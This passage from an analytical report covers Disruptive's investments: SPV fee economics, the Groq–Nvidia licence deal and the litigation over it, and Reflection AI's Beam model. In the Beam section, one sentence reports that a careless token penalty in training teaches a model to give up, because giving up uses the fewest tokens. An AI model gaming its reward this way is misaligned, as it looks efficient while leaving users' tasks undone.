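| Left for investors | $260 million | $280 million |

Netting saves the investors $20 million, but only because one company failed. If both investments had returned $150 million, the carry would have been $20 million under either arrangement.

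The chance of higher carry makes SPVs attractive to managers, including those who already run a fund. When Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm, was preparing to buy OpenAI shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, The Information noted that an SPV would probably earn it carry regardless of how its main fund performed. The SPV would also keep the main fund from holding too much OpenAI stock. By moving to a blind pool, Disruptive may have given up some carry if its contract nets losses against gains.

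Disruptive may have gained a management fee in return. Its fee is not known, but 1% would cost investors $100 million a year and 2% would cost twice that. In the example with two companies, a 2% fee on $200 million is $4 million a year, which would use up the $20 million saving in five years. A 1% fee would use it up in ten. Both would take somewhat longer if the fund deducts its fees from the profit before calculating carry, as many do.

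The same comparison works for the whole fund. If one of its $1 billion investments fails completely and the others do well, netting the loss saves investors $200 million in carry. A 1% fee would cost them $1 billion over ten years, so four or five of the ten companies would have to fail before netting saved that much. With a 2% fee, even seven failures would not be enough. An investor who expects most of the companies to succeed should therefore care more about the management fee than about netting.

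Disruptive's SPVs had placement and advisory fees, but those were probably smaller than ten years of management fees. One fund should also be cheaper and simpler to audit, which matters because the SEC has fined Disruptive over its audits.

### Why some investors prefer SPVs

An SPV investor can turn down a deal for any reason. A university that does not want to own weapons companies can skip a drone maker and still invest in Databricks, and a family that already owns a lot of Databricks can do the opposite. In a blind pool, both get whatever the manager buys. Some fund contracts let investors sit out deals that break the investors' own written rules, but usually not deals that only look too expensive.

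SPV investors also avoid paying fees on idle money. Suppose a limited partner commits $100 million to a fund that charges 2% a year on commitments and invests steadily over two years. The limited partner pays $4 million in fees in that time, roughly half of it on money the manager has not yet asked for. It can earn interest on that money, but has to keep it in safe assets that are easy to sell. With an SPV, it would pay fees only on the money it had invested and could do as it liked with the rest.

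Sabertooth VC shows that a careful manager can succeed at raising money deal by deal. Its founder, Justin Ernest, spent more than five years at the venture firm Playground Global and noticed that family offices and smaller institutions wanted to invest in fast-growing AI companies but could not get access. He decided not to raise a fund, which he says takes a new manager 12 to 18 months. Instead, he secured share allocations first, then offered each deal to a group of about 30 investors, mostly through SPVs.

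In the year before SpaceX listed, Sabertooth invested nearly $400 million in ten companies in this way, including Anthropic, Anduril, Databricks and SpaceX, according to StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. It took part only in funding rounds that the companies had approved. That removes the first weak point in the dentist's chain, because the company has agreed to the purchase. Sabertooth's investors still have to trust Ernest, but not a series of strangers above him.

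Sabertooth invested in Anthropic, although Anthropic says it does not permit SPVs. Sabertooth uses SPVs for most of its investments, so it may have used another structure for this one, or Anthropic may have agreed to an SPV. Either way, a manager with good relationships could get access to a company that publicly turns SPVs away. Disruptive, with 14 years of contacts among founders, could perhaps have done the same.

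The two firms differ most in the size of their investments. Sabertooth's ranged from $10 million to $275 million, and the nine below the largest averaged less than $14 million, which a group of 30 investors can raise even if several decline. Disruptive now wants to put about $1 billion into a single company, two and a half times what Sabertooth invested in the whole year. A group of 30 would have to contribute about $33 million each, then do so again ten weeks later for the next investment.

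## Groq and the $20 billion Nvidia deal

Groq is the best-known of Disruptive's deal-by-deal investments. The firm led the AI chipmaker's $750 million funding round in September 2025. Three months later, Nvidia agreed to pay $17 billion to license Groq's technology, plus $3 billion in stock for the Groq staff it hired. Disruptive probably got back two to two and a half times what it put into that round. Two former Groq engineers are suing over the deal, and the Justice Department is reportedly investigating it.

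### A chip for running trained models

Groq designed its chip for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. If a model has 70 billion weights and each takes up one byte, the list is 70 gigabytes. The hardware has to read nearly all of it to produce the next word or piece of a word.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processor (GPU), keeps the weights in memory chips next to the processor and can read them at about 3.35 terabytes a second. Reading 70 gigabytes takes about a fiftieth of a second, so one user gets at most 48 words a second. A GPU can serve many users with each read, which lowers the cost per word but doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

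Groq's "language processing unit" (LPU) keeps the weights in memory on the processor itself, which is more than 20 times as fast to read. But this memory takes up a lot of space, and Groq's first LPU held only 230 megabytes. The 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 of them, each storing a small part of the list and passing its results to the next. Groq's software plans what each chip will do at each moment, so the chips' clocks need to stay synchronized. The clocks drift slightly, and SiliconANGLE (2025) described a Groq feature that corrects for this automatically.

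The LPU therefore suits customers who will pay more for speed, such as companies running voice assistants. Speed also matters more now that models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that inference already brings in more than 40% of AI-related revenue. Fortune's *Nvidia's Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip building are still unsettled* (2025) interpreted the deal as a hedge by Nvidia, which dominates training but cannot be sure which chips will be cheapest for inference.

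### How much Disruptive invested

Groq raised $640 million at a $2.8 billion valuation in August 2024, in a round led by BlackRock, according to Fortune (2024). Thirteen months later, Disruptive led a $750 million round that valued the company at $6.9 billion, including the new money. If Groq issued no other shares in between, its share price rose by a factor of 2.2. BlackRock invested again, alongside Neuberger Berman, Deutsche Telekom's investment arm, Samsung and Cisco.

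It is slightly unclear how much of the $750 million came from Disruptive. When it announced the round, Groq (2025) said that the firm "has invested nearly $350 million in Groq", which could be its total to date. Brunswick Review gives the same figure for the September round alone. The figure more likely covers only that round, because CNBC's *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq's assets for about $20 billion* put Disruptive's total at more than half a billion dollars in December. If the total had been only $350 million in September, Disruptive would have had to invest another $150 million within three months, during which Groq announced no new round.

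So Disruptive probably supplied almost half of the September round and had put in at least $150 million before it. The dates and prices of those earlier investments are not public, but they matter a lot for Disruptive's profit, since $150 million invested at a $1 billion valuation would have bought almost three times as much of Groq as the same sum in August 2024.

### What Nvidia paid for

The companies announced the deal on Christmas Eve 2025. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and chief executive, would join Nvidia with other senior staff, and Simon Edwards, the finance chief, would take over what remained of Groq. Groq called the deal a non-exclusive licence, which would let it still license the same technology to others, but Davis told CNBC that Nvidia was getting all of Groq's assets except its young cloud business, which rents out computing time on Groq's chips.

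The price consists of $17 billion in cash, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), and $3 billion in restricted stock units, according to the National Law Review. These units are promises of Nvidia shares that employees receive over time if they stay. Early reports described the full price, about $20 billion, as cash.

| Payment | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at closing | $13.0 billion | Groq |
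| Cash due within a year, including interest | $4 billion | Groq |
| Restricted Nvidia stock | $3 billion | Groq employees who joined Nvidia |

If Nvidia counts the year from Christmas Eve, the $4 billion is due by late December 2026.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology but bought none of its shares, customer contracts or existing products. It valued the licensed technology at $2.5 billion and expects to use it for five years. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85% of the two amounts combined, as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any specific asset. Nvidia attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology.

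That percentage depends on how Nvidia valued the technology. Nvidia estimated the cost of recreating it, which can be far less than what the technology will earn. Under accounting rules, a buyer also cannot list a workforce as a separate asset, so Nvidia had to include the engineers' value in goodwill.

A company records goodwill only when it buys a business, so the goodwill also shows that Nvidia's accountants treated the deal as a business purchase, even though Nvidia bought no shares. This does not settle the legal disputes, because corporate and antitrust law have their own tests, but it makes the deal harder to describe as an ordinary licence.

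### Why Nvidia did not buy the whole company

Nvidia could easily have afforded to buy Groq outright. Its operations were producing a little more than $80 billion a year in spare cash, according to a Wall Street Journal column in Mint. The Groq deal cost about three times as much as Nvidia's largest outright acquisition, the networking company Mellanox. The obstacle was regulatory approval, which a large chip merger needs from both the US and China, and China has little reason to help an American chipmaker. A review could have taken more than a year, and Groq's engineers could have left in the meantime.

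A licence-and-hire deal gives the buyer the people and the technology within days. Large technology companies have repeatedly used them since 2024. Microsoft agreed to pay the AI startup Inflection about $650 million to use its models and hire most of its staff. Inflection's investors were to get 1.5 times their money, according to a Reuters source quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*. Globes' *עובדי החברה שנמכרה לאנבידיה במיליארדים*, an Israeli news report, compares the Groq deal with Google's for Character and Meta's for Scale AI.

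The buyer in such a deal pays the startup rather than its shareholders, so investors do not automatically get paid. The startup's board then decides how much of the money to distribute to them and what to do with the rest of the company. Most of the dispute over Groq is about these decisions.

### What the September investment returned

Disruptive has not published its return on Groq. Its $350 million investment at a $6.9 billion valuation would have bought about 5.1% of the company. If Groq issued no more shares before the deal, had no large debts and paid out the whole licence fee in proportion to shareholdings, Disruptive would receive roughly $860 million, or 2.5 times its money.

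Tax would reduce this. Because Nvidia paid a licence fee instead of buying Groq's shares, Groq owed corporate tax first and the shareholders were taxed again on what they received. In a share sale, only the shareholders would have owed tax. The engineers suing over the deal put the extra cost at roughly $3.5 billion. That is plausible, because federal tax at 21% on $17 billion is about $3.6 billion, and Groq could probably deduct some past losses.

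The table also shows what the clients in Disruptive's vehicle would keep after a 20% carry. It leaves out placement and advisory fees.

| Amount shared among Groq's shareholders | Disruptive's 5.1% | Multiple | Left after carry | Multiple after carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, the headline price | $1.01 billion | 2.9x | $882 million | 2.5x |
| $17 billion, the licence fee | $862 million | 2.5x | $760 million | 2.2x |
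| $13.5 billion, after the alleged tax | $685 million | 2.0x | $618 million | 1.8x |

The table includes the first row because *Nvidia Groq Update*, a blog post by ossa-ma, reported that Groq would pay shareholders at the full $20 billion valuation, with 85% up front. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, in which $3 billion of the $20 billion does not go to Groq and only 76% of the fee was due at closing. The third row is probably closest to what happened, although Groq may have kept some cash to run the cloud business.

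Doubling the money in little more than a year is an excellent result, and unusually quick for a late-stage investment, though some of that was luck. Davis had followed Groq for years, which helps explain why he was willing to pay more than twice the previous price. But he told CNBC that the Nvidia deal came together quickly, so he was probably not counting on it in September. Without it, Disruptive would have owned 5% of a highly valued company competing with Nvidia, and might have waited years for an exit.

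### The $6 billion return

Disruptive reportedly claims to have returned over $6 billion to investors on about $1.9 billion, a multiple of about 3.2x. The September investment in Groq could account for only 11% to 14% of the $6 billion. Its multiple of 2.0x to 2.5x is below the firm's average, so it would have lowered that average slightly.

The earlier stake could change this. The next table shows the result at two possible prices, assuming Disruptive had invested exactly $150 million before September 2025. It accounts for the shares Groq issued in the 2024 and 2025 rounds, but not any others. The lower figure in each range is after the alleged tax.

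| Earlier $150 million | Total from Groq | Share of the $6 billion | Multiple on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $0.7–0.9 billion | 11–14% | 3.3–3.4x |
| Invested at $2.8 billion | $1.3–1.7 billion | 22–28% | 3.1–3.3x |
| Invested at $1 billion | $2.1–2.6 billion | 35–44% | 2.4–2.8x |

Even in the last row, more than half of the $6 billion came from other companies. The most likely sources are Palantir, Airbnb and Spotify, which all listed years ago.

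Outsiders cannot check the overall claim. The $1.9 billion might be everything the firm had ever invested or only the part it had already sold. If, for example, it had invested $4 billion in total and exited $1.9 billion of that, the 3.2x would cover only the exits, and the other $2.1 billion could have done much worse. It is also unclear whether the figure is before or after carry, or whether "returned" includes money that investors immediately put back into Groq.

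### Groq after the deal

Groq first tried to sell what it had left. In January 2026 it was looking for a buyer for its cloud unit, which people familiar with the matter valued at more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Groq Is Said to Reach Out to Potential Bidders for Cloud Unit* (2026). The unit was losing money, with more than $40 million in cloud revenue in 2025 against more than $64 million in costs, according to investor documents seen by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The board approached 36 parties, but none made a compelling offer.

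Groq then paid out the licence money, became a limited liability company and bought out its minority shareholders. On 22 June 2026, Groq (2026) announced that it had raised $650 million from Disruptive, Infinitum and existing investors who reinvested. Adam Winter was by then its third chief executive in six months. On 17 August, Groq (2026) announced another $350 million, again led by Disruptive and with "planned participation" from Nvidia, at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

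The Next Web's *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* noted that this was roughly half the valuation of the previous September. The comparison makes the investment look worse than it was. Groq designed chips when it was valued at $6.9 billion, and its shareholders had since received most of a $17 billion fee. The $3.5 billion valuation covered the cloud business they still owned, including up to $1 billion of new cash.

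Groq has stopped designing chips and now rents out computing power, increasingly on Nvidia's equipment. It plans to install Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, according to Downing (2026) in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. Nvidia builds these racks with technology it licensed from Groq, so Groq will be buying equipment based on its own technology. Nvidia is both a supplier to Groq and one of its investors.

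The new business needs far more capital than it has raised. Groq runs 13 data centres with 54 megawatts of power and wants more than 200 megawatts in 2027. An AI data centre costs very roughly $30 million to $40 million per megawatt, including chips, so the expansion would cost $4 billion to $6 billion. Groq will probably have to borrow most of that or raise it from investors, and Disruptive's new fund is an obvious possible source.

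Davis would then be on both sides of the deal, because he is Groq's executive chairman. His chairmanship contradicts the statement in his Brunswick Review profile, published a few months before the June announcement, that he does not sit on boards. He may have joined the board after the profile appeared, but Disruptive seems to have been represented there earlier. According to Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report on the engineers' lawsuit, the engineers name Disruptive, BlackRock, Social Capital and Infinitum as four funds with representatives on the board that approved the Nvidia deal. Disruptive's representative could have been someone other than Davis.

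Groq is a clear exception to the hands-off approach that Davis describes to founders. He helped choose its new strategy and now chairs the company. He might also join the board of a startup that takes $1 billion from the new fund if it changes course.

### The engineers' lawsuit

Benjamin Serebrin and Joshua Rubin, two former Groq engineers who owned shares, filed *Serebrin v. Ross* in the Delaware Court of Chancery on 2 October 2026. They are suing Groq's directors, its officers and the new company, partly on behalf of other shareholders. The four funds are not defendants. It is unclear whether Davis is among the directors being sued.

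They mainly argue that Groq sold itself and should have followed the rules for a sale. Delaware law requires shareholders to approve in advance any sale of "substantially all" of a company's assets. According to Globes, the engineers say that shareholders voted only months after the signing. Under a 1986 ruling involving Revlon, directors who sell a company must also seek the best price reasonably available. The engineers allege that Groq's board held no auction, appointed no independent committee and did not ask an outside adviser whether the price was fair. In December, Davis described Nvidia as getting everything except the cloud business, which is closer to the engineers' account than to Groq's.

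They also allege that the people who approved the deal had conflicts of interest. Ross and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, negotiated with Nvidia while discussing their own jobs there. Insiders received their unvested shares early, while ordinary employees lost unvested options. The funds represented on the board allegedly received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), seats on the new company's board and the right to invest in its later rounds.

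A former engineer who owned 0.01% of Groq, for example, had a $1.7 million share of the licence fee before tax. The table shows how much more an ordinary shareholder like her might have received under each of the main complaints if the court accepted it in full.

| Complaint | Total amount | Her 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| The licence structure caused an extra layer of tax | $3.5 billion | $350,000 |
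| The stock for departing staff was really part of the price | $3 billion | $300,000 |
| The buyout assigned little or no value to the remaining business | $2.5 billion | $250,000 |

The $2.5 billion is the August valuation minus the $1 billion raised since June. A court is unlikely to award all three amounts, and each has weaknesses.

The tax is the largest item, but Nvidia might not have paid $17 billion for Groq's shares, because a merger would have taken longer and regulators could have blocked it. Nvidia can also probably deduct a licence fee from its taxable income over time, which it generally could not do with the price of shares, so it could afford more for a licence. The funds also lost money to this tax. Disruptive's portion would be about $180 million on its September investment alone, so it had no obvious reason to prefer the structure unless it expected to make up the difference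 elsewhere.

Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, doubts the complaint about the stock. The National Law Review reports that he regards the deal as effectively a merger, designed to avoid the usual corporate and antitrust requirements. But he does not find it suspicious that $3 billion, 15% of the total, went to the people who moved to Nvidia, since buyers in ordinary mergers often pay key employees extra to stay. The engineers answer that Nvidia was paying at least partly for a complete, working engineering team, which Groq's shareholders had funded. The court would have to decide how much of the stock was pay for future work and how much was part of the purchase price.

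The complaint about the remaining business is the most serious for Disruptive. Groq bought out the minority holders, and about eight weeks after the June round, investors valued the business at $3.5 billion. If the buyout price was too low, the holders who stayed in, including Disruptive, gained at the expense of those who had to leave. Groq can reply that 36 possible buyers had looked at the business and declined to buy it. The business's value may also have risen because of the new money, the new managers and Nvidia's support, none of which it had at the start of the year.

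Groq called the suit baseless and said it would defend itself vigorously. It told the Financial Times that the licence had brought exceptional value to the company, its investors and its employees. Nvidia declined to comment. The engineers accept that no Delaware court has directly decided whether a licence-and-hire deal should follow the rules for mergers.

The plaintiffs want damages and the return of benefits that insiders and funds received, and they ask the court to cancel the deal or award money instead. Cancelling it would be very difficult, because the engineers have worked at Nvidia for most of a year and its first chip based on Groq's technology went into volume production in August. A payment is more realistic. Disruptive is not a defendant, but it could lose its warrants or other rights in Groq if the court decides the board should not have granted them.

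### The Justice Department inquiry

The Justice Department began looking into the deal soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, which cites The New York Times. The department is investigating whether Nvidia deliberately arranged the deal to avoid an antitrust review.

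Companies normally have to notify the US government before a large acquisition and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Officials generally count an exclusive licence as an acquisition, because the owner gives up the technology. They do not usually count a non-exclusive licence, because the owner can still license the technology to a competitor. Whether Nvidia's deal counts as an acquisition therefore depends largely on whether Groq could really license its technology to Nvidia's competitors.

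Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued in March 2026 that, in practice, few companies would pay for Groq's chip design because its inventors now work for Nvidia and no longer improve it for anyone else. They wrote that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name", in a letter quoted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Groq has since stopped designing chips, which supports their argument.

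A fine for failing to notify would be trivial for Nvidia. The maximum is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year would cost about $20 million, roughly 0.1% of the licence fee. A finding against Nvidia would matter more for later deals. The Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for merger reviews, has also said it will examine whether companies structure deals to escape them.

If officials started treating licence-and-hire deals as mergers, late-stage investors would have a harder time selling to the largest technology companies. Disruptive got its money out of Groq before any such change, but it cannot count on the same kind of exit for the companies in its new fund.

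## Reflection AI and the bet on American open-weight models

Nvidia may do a similar deal with another company in Disruptive's portfolio. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection AI, invest more in it, or license its technology and hire its staff, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026). Disruptive invested in Reflection, a New York startup, in October 2025, before it had released a model that others could download. Its valuation more than tripled in the next six months, though it still hadn't released one. Reflection's first model, Beam, came out in October 2026 and trailed the best Chinese models. American competitors have since overtaken it.

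### Models that anyone can download

A bank that uses a closed AI model such as Claude to check loan applications sends each application to an outside company's servers and pays for the answer. It never receives the model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so the bank can download them, run the model on its own computers and train it further on past loans. The applications stay inside the bank, and the developer cannot withdraw the model or raise its price later.

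Davis and many others call these models "open source". The term is slightly loose, because most developers keep their training data private. The bank can change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

Running one also costs money. Beam has 501 billion weights, which fill about 500 gigabytes at one byte each, so the bank would need a server with several expensive processors just to hold them. Beam uses only 23 billion of the weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computing needed per answer but not the memory.

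### Earning money from a free model

The simplest way to earn money from an open-weight model is to run it for customers who do not want their own servers, and charge them per token. Reflection released Beam under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone, including competitors, sell access without paying Reflection. Reflection's own service was free during a public test and had no price yet, while partners such as the hosting company Baseten set their own prices, according to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Hosting can be a good business for companies that train no large models, and Baseten puts its own valuation at $13 billion.

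Reflection therefore has to sell something besides access. Red Hat did this with Linux, a free operating system, by charging companies for support and tested versions. IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019. Reflection's equivalent is the "AI factory", which combines its models with software for running agents and the computing equipment to run them on. Reflection also offers to build finished applications. For the bank, that might mean a loan-checking system in its own data centre, maintained by Reflection's engineers.

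Olson (2026) reported in *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up* that hedge funds and trading firms are already keen to build private systems on data they would never send to an outside company. But a consultancy could build the same system on Beam without paying anything towards Beam's training. Olson also reported that open-weight models account for only a small part of large companies' AI spending, even though they sometimes handle most of the traffic on platforms that offer many models.

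Reflection has not published any revenue figures. Its best-known agreements are with the US Energy Department, the Pentagon and Shinsegae, a South Korean retail group that plans a 250-megawatt AI factory. The forecasting company FutureSearch describes all of these as memoranda with no price attached. It expects Reflection's revenue to reach a rate of about $60 million a year by the end of 2027, with a range of $5 million to $380 million.

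Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That comes to $6.3 billion, and a contract with the cloud company Nebius adds more than $1 billion. FutureSearch's central estimate of Reflection's annual revenue would cover 12 days of the SpaceX payments.

Either side can now end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. Reflection can therefore stop paying if it runs short of money, but it could also lose most of its computing power in three months if SpaceX found a better use for the chips.

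### From coding agents to an $8 billion valuation

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind and founded Reflection in early 2024. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The company spent its first year on agents that write software. The Information reported that in August 2025 one of the founders flew to California to meet Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who encouraged the company to make open models instead. Nvidia then invested $800 million.

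Huang had a commercial reason to help. Anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, and Nvidia sells most of them. Some of Nvidia's investment probably also returns to it indirectly, since SpaceX bought the Nvidia chips that Reflection rents.

The first two rows below come from Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI raises $2 billion in funding*.

| Funding round | Raised | Valuation | What Reflection was working on |
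|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $130 million | $545 million | Coding agents |
| October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | Open models, none released |
| Spring 2026 | About $2.5 billion | $25 billion before the new money | Open models, none released |

In September, while negotiating its October round, Reflection expected to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of no more than $5.5 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $5.5 billion valuation as AI runs hot*. A month later, investors put in twice as much at a valuation at least 45% higher.

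Disruptive was one of the investors in Reflection AI's $2 billion round. Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025) names it and ten other investors but does not give amounts. TBPN Digest (2025) lists other firms as the round's leaders. If Nvidia's $800 million all went into this round, the remaining $1.2 billion came from at least ten investors, an average of $120 million or less. Disruptive therefore probably invested less than the roughly $350 million it had put into Groq a month earlier.

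Reflection does not fit Disruptive's rule of investing only in companies "at or near public scale". In October 2025 it was less than two years old, had about 60 researchers and engineers, and had just changed its main product. It had the valuation of a late-stage company but not the established business that such companies normally have.

By early 2026 Reflection's valuation was rising too fast for some existing backers. Hornstein wrote in *VC Firms Tap LP Pools, Warehouse Loans for Speedy AI Cash* that B Capital wanted to invest again, but the valuation had more than tripled in six months. Laskin confirmed in April that Reflection was raising money at a $25 billion valuation. The round very likely closed, although news reports in October still described it as under discussion. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) puts the total raised at about $4.7 billion,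 close to the $4.63 billion total of the three rounds in the table.

If the $8 billion valuation included the new cash, every $100 million that Disruptive invested in October 2025 was worth about $310 million on paper by the spring. It is unclear whether Disruptive invested again at the higher price.

### Davis's $100 billion prediction

Davis explained the investment to Brunswick Review in early 2026. He pointed to DeepSeek, a previously obscure Chinese startup whose model shocked the market, and said the company was now worth $300 billion. "I want to own the best US open-source model," he said, and predicted "that's a $100 billion model within a year," presumably referring to the value of the company that made it.

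According to the profile, US companies are "restricted from using Chinese models", and few American alternatives perform as well. An American company that matched the Chinese models would have little competition in a large market.

"Restricted" is too strong a word for Chinese models in the US. In November 2026 Baseten began offering models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers to business customers through Microsoft's cloud. Many US companies already use Chinese models because they cost less, Marshall reported. A company can run these models on American servers without sending data to China, though it may still worry about hidden flaws in the weights.

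Olson reported that banks and the Pentagon are reluctant to use Chinese models because of security risks. Amazon's cloud customers also worry that new rules could ban these models or require companies to disclose their use, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Davis was right that there is demand for an American alternative, but so far most US companies can still choose Chinese models.

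For Davis's prediction about price to come true, Reflection would have to be worth about 3.6 times its value after the 2026 round by roughly the spring of 2027. The valuations of its Chinese competitors do not offer much support for that. Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, recently raised money at a $50 billion valuation, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. That is half of what Davis predicted for the best American developer, and Reflection is not currently the best.

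### How good Beam is

In January 2026, Antonoglou told Heath (2026), in *Inside Reflection*, that he hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later that year. Beam was less ambitious. Reflection presented it as an efficient model for coding and agents, and the company's own figures put it behind the leaders. The scores below come from Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Terminal-Bench tests how well models work on a computer's command line, and DeepSWE tests software engineering.

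| Model | Developer's country | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | US | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88.3 | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 90.6 | 74.2 |

Reflection argues that Beam matches GLM 5.2 in advanced reasoning with a quarter to a third of the computing. It trained the model on more than 100 million attempts at practice tasks, with a penalty for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that a careless version of this penalty teaches a model to give up, since giving up uses the fewest tokens. To avoid this, Reflection kept training the model until it learned to be both correct and brief.

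The saving is an estimate. Reflection multiplied the number of weights active for each token by the average number of tokens, then doubled the result. The calculation leaves out the computing needed to read the prompt, which can be considerable when an agent has to read a whole codebase. Reflection's chart of scores against token use also omits DeepSeek, as Marshall noted.

Using fewer tokens can still save a customer money. If Beam needed half as many tokens as a competitor that charges $3 per million, a host could charge $6 per million for Beam and the customer would pay the same per task. But the customer also pays for failed attempts. On DeepSWE, Beam solved 44.4% of the tasks and DeepSeek's model solved 74.2%, so Beam would have to cost about 40% less per attempt to cost the same per solved task. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax also both cut their prices in the week that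 Beam's weights came out, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines many tests into one index. Beam first scored 30, which placed it tenth among open-weight models. The firm has since changed its scale, and Beam now scores about 17.7, against 46.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to FutureSearch. Inkling 2 Small, a small model from the American startup Thinking Machines, scores about 30.6. That gap is more worrying for Davis, because he wanted to own the best US open model.

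Reflection's models may improve quickly. Beam's scores were still rising when its training ended, and the company is already training a successor. Reflection reportedly planned a larger model for early 2027, which would be just in time for Davis's deadline. But FutureSearch gives a Reflection model only an 11% chance of leading the open-weight ranking at any point before 2028.

### Amazon as a competitor

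Few American companies were offering strong open-weight models when Davis made his prediction, but several were by December 2026. Meta released Muse Spark Open the day before Beam's weights came out, and Nvidia released its own open models the same week. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon says Ergo beat every other US open-weight model on all seven coding tests it published, according to Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Cheap U.S. Contender in Amazon Ergo*.

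| | Beam | Muse Spark Open | Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reflection | Meta | Amazon |
| Total weights | 501 billion | 816 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 23 billion | 42 billion | 55 billion |
| Price per million output tokens | Free test at launch | $4.25 | $3 |
| Large companies may resell access | Yes | Only by agreement with Meta | Restricted |

A ban on Chinese models would help Reflection against Moonshot and DeepSeek, but it would help Amazon just as much. A bank that wants an American model can rent Ergo through the cloud account it may already have. Amazon will also cover the bank's legal costs if someone claims that Ergo's output infringes their intellectual property. A young company that is losing money would struggle to make as convincing a promise.

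Amazon can also afford to earn nothing from the model itself, because it makes money when customers rent its computers to run it. Its profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $20.7 billion, more than four times what Reflection has ever raised. Amazon's cloud division is one of Beam's launch partners, so Reflection relies partly on a competitor to reach customers.

Beam has some advantages over Ergo. It needs less than half the memory, which matters to a bank that buys its own servers. Its licence also lets Amazon's large cloud rivals sell it freely, whereas they would face restrictions on selling Ergo and might not want to promote an Amazon model anyway. This should bring Beam more users, but most of the hosting revenue would go to the cloud companies.

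Foreign governments may be a better market. Some want AI systems that they control, and the US government wants them to buy from American companies. It helped arrange Reflection's work in South Korea and plans similar deals, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). A government that wants to avoid depending on a large US cloud company might choose Reflection over Amazon. It could also choose a European supplier such as Mistral in Paris, which released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web.

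Demand for non-Chinese models gives Reflection a chance to compete but little protection from other American companies. It needs a clearly better model or services that customers cannot easily get elsewhere, and it has not yet shown that it has either.

### Paying for expected revenue

Cognition, which makes coding agents, shows what investors will pay for existing AI revenue. It raised money in December 2026 at a valuation of $78 billion, with annual revenue running at more than $1.4 billion, according to Reuters' *AI startup Cognition valued at US$78 billion in $3 billion funding round*. That is about $56 of valuation per dollar of annual revenue, which is already very expensive. At the same ratio, Reflection would need annual revenue of about $490 million to justify its 2026 valuation and $1.8 billion to reach $100 billion. Even the top of FutureSearch's range for the end of 2027 is below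 $490 million.

Cognition's business is also close to what Reflection did before Huang encouraged it to change. Coding agents might not have worked as well for Reflection, but the comparison shows how much its investors gave up in the hope of a larger market.

Disruptive can still make money even if Reflection never earns much. It bought at less than a third of the 2026 valuation, so the company could lose half its value and Disruptive would still have a paper profit. Startup investors also usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything. If Reflection's investors have these terms, a sale for $5 billion, a fifth of the 2026 valuation, would roughly cover their investment. A licence-and-hire deal like Groq's might not trigger this right, because nobody would be buying the company.

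Nvidia is the most obvious buyer for Reflection. It has already agreed to pay $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia discusses boosting Reflection investment, computing deal*. The people who described Nvidia's talks with Reflection thought an agreement could come within weeks, but neither company has announced one. Nvidia might pay well to get Reflection's researchers and increase demand for Nvidia chips, even if Beam earns little. Disruptive's return would then depend on Reflection's value to one buyer, which differs from the bet Davis described.

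Without a sale, Reflection will need more money. It has raised about $4.7 billion, but its computing contracts alone total more than $7 billion. If Disruptive's new fund invested its usual $1 billion, that would cover Reflection's payments to SpaceX for less than seven months.

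## Shield AI, Helsing and venture money in defence

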